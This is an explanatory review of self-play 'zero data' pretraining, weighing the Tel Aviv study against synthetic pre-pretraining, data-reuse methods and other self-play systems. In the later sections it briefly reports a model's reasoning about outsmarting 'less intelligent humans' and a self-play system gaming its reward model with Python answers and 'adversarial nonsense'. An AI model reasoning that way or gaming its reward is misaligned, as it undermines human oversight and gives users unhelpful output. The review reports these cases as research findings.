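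It is often unclear whether a pattern is universal or contingent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values because of how surfaces and light behave in our world, so this pattern could count as contingent. But a short program that changes a number in small steps produces the same pattern, so the learner can pick it up in self-play. In practice, "universal" seems to mean "common among the programs that the generator writes for this machine", and a different machine would change which patterns count as universal.

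This may be why the exponents differ so much between datasets. The same learners produced all of them, so the rate $\eta$ at which universal structure accumulates is the same for every dataset. Within the formula, the differences must then come mostly from $\gamma$, which measures how much each dataset benefits from that structure. Using a single quantity $D_u$ for all kinds of data is therefore a simplification. Sound and English text probably draw on different parts of what the learner knows.

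### Why facts stay out of reach

For facts about the world, the original objection still holds. Let $W$ stand for some fact, $X$ for everything that self-play starts from, and $Y$ for everything it produces. The data processing inequality says that

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W),$$

where $I(X;W)$ is the amount of information that $X$ gives about $W$. The training code and the random numbers say nothing about the capital of Australia, so the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of computing can raise the left-hand side above it.

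A limited observer gains from computation only when the answer follows from the starting point but is hard to work out. For example, chess strategy follows from the rules of the game, and addition follows from how the machine works. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't follow from the rules of chess or the workings of the machine. The machine can print "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but a program that prints "Brisbane" instead is just as short and as likely. The reward provides no way to distinguish the two either, because it depends only on how the learner's weights have changed in response to programs that contain no information about Australia.

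The learner can still use a fact that appears in its input. If the first paragraph of a web page mentions Canberra, the learner may well predict the name correctly further down by copying it. The learner doesn't retain the name for the next page, because its weights don't change during a test.

Cowsik and colleagues also use the split to sort other kinds of synthetic data. Artificial languages and abstract puzzles mainly add universal structure, as self-play does. Other methods start from a small collection of real documents and have a language model restate them or spell out the connections between them. These methods add no facts beyond those already in the documents and the language model, but they can help a new model learn more of the facts in each document. In the formula, they raise the useful amount of $D_c$, which self-play can't do however long it runs.

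## Using the trained learner as a starting point for real data

The self-play learner can't replace a language model, but it may be a better starting point for one than random weights. Training a model on artificial data before natural data is called pre-pretraining. This is the most likely practical use of self-play because the learner doesn't have to predict text well on its own. It only has to make the later training more efficient or improve the resulting model.

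### Two starting points compared

Cowsik and colleagues trained their largest model, with 24.4 million weights, on natural data from two starting points: random weights and the self-play learner's final checkpoint (saved copy). They call the second a warm start. They trained separately on about 255 million bytes of web text, 146 million bytes of CIFAR-10 photographs and 152 million bytes of sound from ESC-50, a collection of short recordings of everyday sounds such as rain and barking dogs.

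The researchers tuned each starting point separately, since step sizes that suit random weights can ruin weights that already do something useful. They tried three learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and discourages memorising. They ran each of the 12 combinations with four seeds and kept the combination with the lowest average final error. A run counted as converged when its error on held-out data had improved by less than 0.005 bits per byte at five evaluations in a row. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over 200 more steps.

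| Data | From random weights | From the self-play checkpoint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 496 million bytes (3.3 passes) | 320 million bytes (2.1 passes) | 35% |
| Images | 588 million bytes (4.0 passes) | 421 million bytes (2.9 passes) | 28% |

The warm start reached every level of error first on text, sound and images. The researchers single out the savings on sound and images as substantial, and they show the text result only as a curve. The gap in error had narrowed considerably by the end, so the clearest gain is speed.

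The warm start reduces the number of passes needed over the same data. Training from either starting point went through all 152 million bytes of sound at least twice, so the experiment doesn't show that a warm start can make up for missing recordings. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with smaller collections.

The byte counts also show only when each run stopped improving, and runs from the two starting points may have stopped at different errors. The curves are better evidence than the byte counts because they compare the runs at equal error.

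The experiment also did not include learners trained on random grammars as a third starting point. Before seeing any natural data, these learners predicted text better than self-play learners did, so they might have been a better starting point for training on text.

### What the head start costs

The comparison leaves out the computing power spent on self-play. Suppose the checkpoint came from a full-length run of 34.36 billion bytes, and a byte costs the same in both stages. Each sound run saves 176 million bytes, so the number of runs needed to repay the self-play is

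$$\frac{34{,}360\ \text{million}}{176\ \text{million}}\approx 195 .$$

For images it is 206. Neither figure includes the generator, which is as large as the learner, or the extra calculation needed for each program's reward.

The researchers reply that self-play only has to be run once, so its compute can be spread over many later runs. The same checkpoint served all three kinds of data, much as developers reuse one pretrained model for many fine-tuning tasks. The researchers' own tuning took 48 warm-start runs for each kind of data. If all 96 runs on sound and images had saved as much compute as the chosen ones, together they would have made up for nearly half of what self-play used.

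The analogy with fine-tuning is limited, though, because reusing a pretrained model avoids almost all of the pretraining every time, while this warm start saves about a third of a small run. The checkpoint also fits only models of the same design and size. People who work with small models may well train the same design hundreds of times, but hardly anyone does that with a large one.

A shorter self-play run might take fewer later runs to offset. The learning rate stayed constant during self-play, so a checkpoint from any point in the run is as good as the end of a shorter run. If a checkpoint from the first billion bytes gave the same saving on sound, six training runs on sound would offset the self-play that produced it. Cowsik and colleagues report a warm start only from the final checkpoint, but work on other artificial first stages suggests that a small amount of such training can be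 enough.

### Cheaper artificial first stages

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The one that worked best consists of many types of brackets. Every opening bracket must be closed later, but pairs may cross, as in `([)]`. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on web text. A token is a fragment of a word, about four bytes of English. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the error that a model trained on text alone reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33%.

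Hu and colleagues judge such trades by the marginal rate of substitution, which is the number of natural tokens that one artificial token saves. The rate was about 17 for the brackets. For self-play and a single sound run, it is 176 million divided by 34.36 billion, or about 0.005.

They also found that a first stage can go on too long. With a smaller model of 160 million weights, the shortest bracket stage they tried, about 30 million tokens, worked best, and longer ones eventually did harm. Training first on strings of random symbols also did harm. The full 34.36 billion bytes of self-play may therefore be more than the warm start needs, and may even make it worse.

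*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses training sequences generated by cellular automata on a grid. Each cell has one of ten values, and a small neural network with random weights serves as the update rule. Every sequence comes from a new network, so the model has to infer the rule from the sequence, as the self-play learner does.

A model with 3 billion weights was trained first on 164 million tokens of this data and then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. It reached the ordinary run's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, even counting the first stage, and ended with 6% lower perplexity. Perplexity is $2^b$, where $b$ is the error in bits per token, so a 6% fall is about 0.09 bits per token, or roughly 0.02 bits per byte. A difference this small can represent a lot of training because the error falls very slowly late in a run.

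Fairly simple automata helped most when the later data was computer code, and more complex ones helped most when it was web text. Lee and colleagues could choose the complexity by filtering sequences according to how well gzip compressed them. The self-play reward has no comparable setting for adjusting complexity to suit a particular kind of natural data.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that a small amount of abstract, rule-based data sped up later training on text, code and informal mathematics, and that adding more was not always better. The tests used models with up to 1.3 billion weights and up to 10 billion tokens.

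Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They used Hu and colleagues' brackets on models with up to 7 billion weights. At 3 billion weights, a first stage that made up about 1% of the training saved at least 21 billion tokens, judged by the average score on ten benchmarks. The average gain fell from 1.3 points to 0.6 at 7 billion weights, although the larger model also had far less training data for its size.

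Yamaguchi and colleagues doubt Hu and colleagues' proposal that the brackets teach grammar, because scores on grammar tests didn't reliably improve. They think the useful skill is finding a specific earlier position in a long sequence, which brackets and automata both require. Deleting repeated symbols from a list requires only a record of which symbols have appeared, and a first stage of training on that task lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. If they are right, the self-play learner's near-perfect score on associative recall is a good sign for training it on real data.

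The token counts give a rough comparison:

| First stage | Weights | Artificial tokens | Natural tokens saved in one run | Saved per artificial token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, then sound (Cowsik and colleagues) | 24.4 million | 34.36 billion | 0.18 billion | 0.005 |
| Brackets (Hu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.03 billion | 0.53 billion | 17 |
| Brackets (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 3 billion | 1.05 billion | at least 21 billion | at least 20 |
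| Automata (Lee and colleagues) | 3 billion | 0.16 billion | about 37 billion | about 225 |

The comparison puts self-play at a disadvantage, because a longer run leaves more training to save. Even a checkpoint that removed the need for further training on sound would have scored only 0.014. But the other methods also use little compute in absolute terms, and none of them requires a second model.

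### Whether any first stage earns its keep

Weak baselines may explain part of these savings. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a model of 400 million weights and improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original. They then changed only the standard deviation of the initial random numbers that represent each token, from 1 to 0.02. That improved the ordinary run, which used no artificial data, by 9.0%, and the run with automata no longer had an advantage.

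So a first stage can look useful partly because it repairs a badly chosen random start. Lee and colleagues had tested for something similar by building random weights that copied simple statistics of trained ones, and training on automata still worked better. Both results can hold if those statistics missed whatever the new spread corrected.

The same doubt applies to the self-play comparison. Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay but do not report tuning the initial random weights.

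Stern and colleagues then gave every method the same total computing power. One set of runs used all of it on natural text, while others used the first 1% to 10% on brackets, automata or another artificial language. No first stage gave a lower error on text than training on text alone. This was true even when the text was limited to 100 million tokens, so that the text-only runs used the extra computing power to make more passes over the same text. It was also true for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens.

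When the first stage was not counted toward the training budget, it helped if text was scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, training first on either brackets or automata beat the best ordinary run. By a billion tokens the advantage had disappeared, at least with well-chosen initial weights.

The 255 million bytes of text in the self-play experiment come to only about 60 million ordinary tokens. In Stern and colleagues' tests, a first stage helped in this range when its computing power wasn't counted, so the warm start's lead on text is what their results would suggest. Their results also suggest that the lead would vanish if the computing power used for self-play were counted. Nobody knows whether the same is true for sound and images, where the self-play checkpoint saved the most, because Stern and colleagues tested only language and say that other kinds of data could turn out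 differently.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark gains are harder to reconcile with these results. They kept the initial weights the same throughout, so the objection about weak baselines applies to them. But their models were up to eight times as large as Stern and colleagues' largest. A first stage of ordinary text also gave almost no gain, which rules out extra training steps as the explanation. The evidence on models with several billion weights therefore still favours a short first stage, though only on benchmarks.

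Stern and colleagues also found that models start to lose what they learned from artificial data as soon as training switches to text. Mixing 5% artificial data into every batch prevented this but did not clearly improve text prediction. Models may still keep some of what they learned. Hu and colleagues found that the parts of the network that had handled brackets still mattered more for predicting text than randomly chosen parts did.

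The learner could also train on real text and the generator's self-play exercises at the same time. Cowsik and colleagues say self-play doesn't have to start from random weights, but they haven't tried this.

### Getting more from the data one has

Developers who are short of natural data can generate artificial data, or they can get more out of the data they have by training on them repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited models to 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on computing power. With the usual methods, the error on new text eventually rose as the models memorised the training text, and larger models had the same problem.

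Raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual setting fixed this, and larger models then kept improving. Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size gave a factor of 5.17.

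Running five models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a single small model on real text mixed with text written by an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* reports that, when data are scarce, training a model on the output of another model no larger than itself works better than weight decay alone.

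These factors describe savings in data, which the self-play experiment did not measure. Savings have also been found outside text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) at the company Q Labs applied one method to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. They save 64 copies of a model during a single run and average the copies' predictions. They also pass the data through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights that could memorise the data. Established methods would have needed up to 56 times as much data to match the results on molecules, and up to 24 times as much on DNA and crystals.

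Such factors can correspond to small differences in error. On 20 million tokens of molecules, the method had an error of about 0.86 bits per token, compared with about 0.88 for carefully tuned repetition. Such repetition is strong competition for self-play, whose main attraction is that it helps with many kinds of data.

The two approaches could be combined, since any of these methods can start from a self-play checkpoint. The existing experiment provides little evidence of how well that would work. Its weight decay went up to 0.8, the best value for Kim and colleagues' smallest model, so the baseline was reasonable in that respect. But the experiment compared single models and made only three or four passes over sound and images, while Kim and colleagues' smaller models did best with 16.

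### Choosing a method, and testing it at scale

For someone with plenty of text and a fixed computing budget, the evidence best supports using that budget to train on text and choosing the initial weights carefully. A bracket or automaton stage that uses about 1% of the budget may be worth trying, particularly for a model with billions of weights. Whether it helps with code is disputed. Lee and colleagues found 4 to 5% lower perplexity on code and mathematics, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark gain shrank to 0.2 points when the natural data contained only code and mathematics. But those benchmarks mostly tested general language skills, so a short trial on the code itself would be more informative than either result.

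When natural data are scarce but computing power is plentiful, the first method to try should be repeating the data with strong weight decay and averaging models. It has the largest measured savings in data, and it works for text and several kinds of scientific data.

A self-play checkpoint makes sense for someone who trains many small models of the same design on raw sound or images and can get the checkpoint from someone else. On present figures, it takes about 200 later runs to save as much compute as producing the checkpoint uses.

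A test at larger scale would have to count all the compute self-play uses, including that for the learner, the generator, running programs and calculating rewards. A model trained only on natural data should get the same total compute, well-chosen initial weights, strong weight decay and as many passes over the data as it can benefit from. The test should vary both the amount of natural data and the number of passes, and report the final error and the compute needed to reach fixed levels of error.

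The comparison also needs other warm starts. Checkpoints trained on brackets, random grammars and random programs would show whether the generator improves on those data sources. Another control is the self-play checkpoint with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps each layer's distribution of weights but destroys what the model learned, so if the shuffled checkpoint worked equally well, self-play would have helped only by giving the weights a better distribution than random initialization does.

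The most important thing to measure is how much self-play data a larger model needs. The 24.4-million-weight learner trained on up to 1,400 bytes per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would need 1.4 trillion bytes, whereas under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight it would need only about 80 billion bytes of text. Unless much less self-play data is enough, the first stage would take many times more computation than the training it is meant to shorten.

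## Judging what "zero data" means

The paper's title uses "zero data" because neither model in the Tel Aviv study trained on text, images or any other natural data. Other researchers also use the term for systems that start with a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. To compare such claims, readers need to know what people supplied in each case.

### Five things to check

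Information about the world can enter a system through any of the following:

1. The starting weights. A pretrained model already has facts, languages and skills stored in its weights, so later training may only bring out abilities it had. Random weights store none of this.
2. The rules or the checker. Something has to determine what a move, a program or a proof leads to. The rules of chess fit on a page and contain no advice on good play. A model that scores answers can also act as a checker, but it may have learned its standards from thousands of human judgements.
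3. The form of the tasks. People usually decide whether a system will play games, prove theorems or predict bytes. The closer the practice is to the final test, the more they have contributed to the result.
4. The data used for tuning. Researchers try out many settings and keep those that work best. If they judge this by the error on web text, web text has influenced the model even though the model never trained on it.
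5. The data used for testing. A good score on the practised task shows less than a good score on something unrelated. The way researchers encode the test data can also make it easier or harder.

### Systems that start from random weights

AlphaZero started from random weights and the rules of a game, which determine both the legal moves and the winner. It reached superhuman strength without studying any human games. But it was tested on the same game it had practised, and a network trained on chess has to start again to learn Go.

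In *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman, Haber and Goodman (2024) tried something similar in mathematics. Their system, Minimo, starts from random weights, a set of axioms and a program that checks proofs. It proposes conjectures and tries to prove them, and it got better at both. As with chess, the axioms determine what is true but don't show how to find a proof. Cowsik and colleagues, including Goodman, mention Minimo in the Tel Aviv study as an exception among recent self-play systems, most of which start from pretrained language models.

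### Systems that start from a language model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on puzzles it made up about short Python programs. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter supplied the right answers. The researchers provided one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

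The model was Qwen2.5, which had already trained on a great deal of text and code. The coding version with 7 billion weights raised its average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people had selected. Qwen2.5's average on mathematics alone rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the new training was all on code.

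Several results suggest that the gains depended heavily on pretraining. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, which started with a far lower score, gained only 3.2. In another test, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model for solving puzzles but not for setting them. The general-purpose model with 7 billion weights still rose from 39.8% to 45.4%, compared with 46.8% under the full method, so about four fifths of the gain remained. A pretrained model can evidently write useful exercises without special training. In the Tel Aviv study, by contrast, removing the trained generator eliminated most of the small learner's improvement on web text.

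Absolute Zero probably could not start from random weights, because an untrained model would hardly ever write a valid Python program. The method replaces the later stage of training on selected problems. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the same 7-billion-weight model scored 46.7%, almost exactly the score the general-purpose model reached through self-play.

The first version of the *Absolute Zero* abstract said that the method did not rely on "any external data". The later conference abstract is slightly more precise and says "any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on another model's answers. Both versions describe the system as trained entirely without external data.

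Zhao and colleagues also saw worrying reasoning in the Llama model, which once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

Pretraining also affects which tasks a model invents. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* had several language models write 1,000 queries each with no examples to imitate, and the models produced markedly different kinds of query. The researchers scored each collection's variety by estimating how many distinct kinds of query it contained. The most varied collection, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12, compared with 20 for a standard set of 175 example tasks. Prompting the query-writer with that set raised the score to 29. A model without seed data therefore draws on what it learned in pretraining, and a small amount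 of outside data can considerably broaden the range of tasks it invents.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The model wrote instructions for itself and answered them. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the original Llama model added points using the researchers' seven-part marking scheme. The researchers say that "the only time we expose our model to data is during evaluation". That is true of direct exposure, but a reward model learns from examples of better and worse answers, and its scores pass on some of that information.

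With GPT-4o as judge, the trained model beat the original 40.6% of the time. The baseline is one third, because the original wins, draws and loses equally often against itself. Training with a dataset of instructions gave 40.9%. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* first claimed in its abstract that self-play worked better than methods that use data. This was true for some kinds of instruction but not for the overall average. The later abstract leaves out that claim and adds tests in mathematics and coding.

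*SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to try to improve reasoning. The games come from TextArena, a collection that another team maintains. People therefore supply the rules, as they did for AlphaZero, but reasoning well is a broader goal than winning the games.

Many systems from 2026 also use the zero-data label. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual two roles, a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a challenger learns to set tasks at the limit of the solver's ability, and a verifier checks the results. The paper argues against adding a model to grade individual reasoning steps, because that would bring back the outside supervision that self-play is supposed to remove. But the challenger is itself a language model, which brings in far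 more human data than a grader would need.

*SPADE* (2026) likewise counts Absolute Zero among "fully data-free methods", along with R-Zero, in which two copies of a language model act as challenger and solver. In this literature, "zero data" usually means nobody supplies new tasks or answers after pretraining.

The 2026 results are hard to rank because the systems train on different tasks and are evaluated on different tests. Starting from 32 tasks, Pu and colleagues achieved a large, well-documented gain with their filter for faulty programs.

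| System | Starting weights | Rules or checker | Practice tasks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random | Rules of the game | Games against itself | Superhuman play at the practised game |
| Minimo | Random | Axioms and a proof checker | Conjectures to prove | Better at posing and proving conjectures |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 coding model, 7 billion weights | Python interpreter | Puzzles about programs | Coding and mathematics average up from 40.2% to 50.4% |
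| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Reward model and marking scheme | Instructions to follow | Beats the original 40.6% of the time, against a baseline of 33.3% |
| SPIRAL | Pretrained language model | Rules of the games | Zero-sum games | Better reasoning |
| Pu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Python interpreter and filter | Predicting program output | Accuracy on the practised task up from 14% to about 70% |
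| Self-play pretraining | Random | Simple universal machine | Predicting the next byte | 5.34 bits per byte on web text with one million weights, where 8 is blind guessing |

The last row has the weakest practical result, but it is the only one in which a model that started from random weights improved on text.

### Where self-play stalls or degrades

The systems that start from language models often improve quickly and then stop improving. According to *SPADE*, R-Zero levels off after a few iterations. In *Absolute Zero*, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights kept improving beyond 200 training steps on tasks like those they had practised, while the 3-billion-weight model seemed to level off.

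Pu and colleagues examined in detail how a model's training stalled. For the first 160 steps, the model learned rapidly from new tasks. It then made slower progress by repeating old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the tasks it proposed were suitable for training, and most of the others were too easy or too hard for the solver.

Loosening the filter to let in more tasks made the results worse. In one run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of the faulty programs. At step 450, accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% under the strict filter. When they loosened the filter from the start, accuracy was still 65% with a fifth of the faulty programs admitted, but only 0.4% with two fifths. The method therefore depends heavily on the checker, even though the checker contributes no tasks or answers. Pu and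 colleagues suggest a better curriculum or occasional tasks from outside, but with outside tasks the method could no longer claim to use zero data.

A model can also learn to exploit its checker. With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues' system began answering most instructions in Python, even when that was unhelpful. Some runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". Adding the marking scheme prevented this.

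*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* found a similar pattern when a model was trained repeatedly on its own answers. The score of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights rose from 45.3 to 50.6 points over three iterations, but further training helped little or did harm. The experiment used some labelled data, so it is only indirect evidence about systems that use none.

Cowsik and colleagues report no such stall, but one would be hard to see in their scaling curves. Each curve keeps only the lowest errors, so if extra self-play stops helping, the curve ends at the last improvement. Plotting each run's error to the end of training would show whether it levelled off or started to rise.

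### What people supplied in the Tel Aviv study

On the first item of the checklist, the Tel Aviv study has a stronger claim to "zero data" than any system that begins with a language model, because both of its networks start from random weights. The researchers did set the generator to start with nearly uniform odds over programs, but those odds come from a mathematical formula and contain no facts about the world.

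They supplied more through the machine, because its ten shortcuts come from human programming habits. The shortcut `C`, for example, appears twice in the Fibonacci program `,[.C>.C>]`. Written out in basic instructions, each `C` takes nine symbols:

$$\texttt{C}=\texttt{[->+>+<<]}.$$

The whole program then has 25 symbols instead of 9. With only the basic instructions and the end mark, a random program would begin with it once in $9^{25}$ draws. With the shortcuts, this would happen once in $19^9$ draws, or about two trillion times as often. The shortcuts therefore make the generator more likely to produce Fibonacci numbers, although nobody explicitly included them.

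The researchers also chose the form of the tasks. The learner practises predicting the next byte and is then tested on the same skill. The archive keeps programs of varied lengths and loop depths, which reflects a human judgement about what makes programs usefully different. The researchers also adopted the Llama architecture, which had already worked well on text. However, neither the architecture nor the shortcuts can explain self-play's lead over random programs, because the researchers used the same ones for both.

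The way some of the test data is encoded may also help the learner. The DNA file stores its eight symbols as the numbers 0 to 7. Every cell on the machine's tape starts at 0, so short programs that count upwards from there print small numbers early on. This may make DNA easier for the learner than it would be with the usual letter codes, which lie between 65 and 116 for these symbols. Yoran and colleagues had already released the file in this form, so Cowsik and colleagues did not choose the encoding to suit their learner. Repeating the test with eight other byte values would show whether the encoding affects the result.

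### How much tuning on real data matters

The clearest exception to "zero data" is the tuning, because Cowsik and colleagues chose the settings for every model size that gave the lowest average error on web text and DNA. They tuned the learner's step size, the ratio of the generator's step size to the learner's, the batch size and the strength of the penalty that keeps the generator near the prior. They acknowledge "limited leakage" but say that natural data never entered a gradient update.

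For facts about the world, the reply is convincing. A choice among $k$ options can convey at most $\log_2 k$ bits about the data that guided it. If the researchers had considered five values for each of the four settings, there would be $5^4=625$ combinations, and the choice could convey at most

$$\log_2 625\approx 9.3\ \text{bits}$$

for each model size. Picking out one six-letter string from all the possible ones takes about 28 bits. The settings could not have taught the learner to spell "enough", let alone the rest of English.

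But a few bits can greatly affect how well training works. In the tests of the reward, some runs with a one-step window broke down, while others that differed only in their random start did not. A setting that prevents such breakdowns can lower the error by several bits without conveying any facts. The strength of the penalty also affects which programs the generator writes, so tuning it on text may favour exercises that happen to suit text.

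Cowsik and colleagues give a practical reason for the tuning. Self-play has no obvious internal measure of which settings are best, and poor settings could prevent clean scaling curves. Someone with no natural data would therefore not know which settings to use and might not get the same curves. The study shows that a learner can improve on natural data without training on it, but doesn't yet show that researchers can run the whole procedure without looking at any.

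The tuning is also unlikely to explain why self-play did better than random programs, because the researchers tuned both on the same mixture of web text and DNA. But self-play had more to tune, since random programs need no generator, and this may have given it a slight advantage.

The researchers didn't use images, sound or melodies to choose these settings, so results on them are better evidence of transfer than results on text or DNA. They didn't use formal proofs or C code either, but C code contains English comments and has more in common with web text. The image and sound results are not completely independent, because the researchers drew each curve through the lowest errors on that kind of data. Picking the best of many results makes the errors slightly lower than they would be on new files, though this is common in scaling studies.

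The reward is harder to assess, because Cowsik and colleagues do not say how they judged the candidate rewards in their small-scale search. If they used error on natural data, their choice conveyed only a few more bits of information about that data. But the reward guides every update of the generator, and changing it made a large difference in their published comparisons.

A stricter experiment would choose both the reward and the settings without natural data. One possible criterion is epiplexity, which rose along with performance on natural data in the snapshot experiment. Researchers could tune small models to produce programs with high epiplexity, fix all the settings and then test once on natural data. To measure how much the leakage helps, they could also report how much worse this learner does than one tuned on web text.

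### The paper and the public claims

The paper's abstract calls the method "an initial proof-of-concept", but public accounts were more enthusiastic. Wullman called training without real-world data a long-sought "holy grail" of AI and the study a significant breakthrough, though the same article also called it a demonstration of feasibility. Yoav Levine said the study had "disproved this fundamental assumption", apparently meaning the belief that AI must learn from real-world data.

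Whether the study contradicts the assumption depends on how one states it. If the assumption is that a model can't get better at predicting natural data without training on some, the study does contradict it. But Bloem had already shown in 2025 that a model can do this by training on sequences from random networks, and Cowsik and colleagues describe that work as the closest to their own. They add a generator that adapts to the learner, a wider range of tests and fitted scaling curves.

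The study doesn't refute the assumption that a useful language model needs natural data, since the learner predicts English poorly and can't acquire facts.

The Jerusalem Post wrote that the system improves "without relying on human-generated content or external datasets". That is true of the training sequences, but the tuning relied on two external datasets, one of which was human writing. The newspaper also described the exercises as increasingly difficult, although Cowsik and colleagues had rejected difficulty as a reward. Xinhua reported more cautiously that the method could help future systems learn more efficiently once they encounter real data.

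### Independent checks so far

Neither Xinhua nor The Jerusalem Post quotes a researcher from outside the project. By early December 2026, about ten weeks after the paper appeared, there was no sign of an independent replication or a detailed published critique. That is a short time for other groups to repeat an experiment with thousands of training rounds, so the lack of a replication is weak evidence about whether the results are right.

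The study would be much easier to replicate with its code. The paper links to published software for one step of the reward calculation, but not to the researchers' own training code. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, released the code, models and logs for Absolute Zero. Pu and colleagues later studied the same kind of training under controlled conditions.

Much of the self-play method could still be rebuilt from the paper, which gives the machine's instructions, the reward formula and the rules of the archive, but some details are missing. Every program has a limited number of steps and limited memory, but the appendix on the machine doesn't give the figures. These limits affect which programs have time to print a long sequence, so different limits could change both the generator's rewards and the results for random programs.
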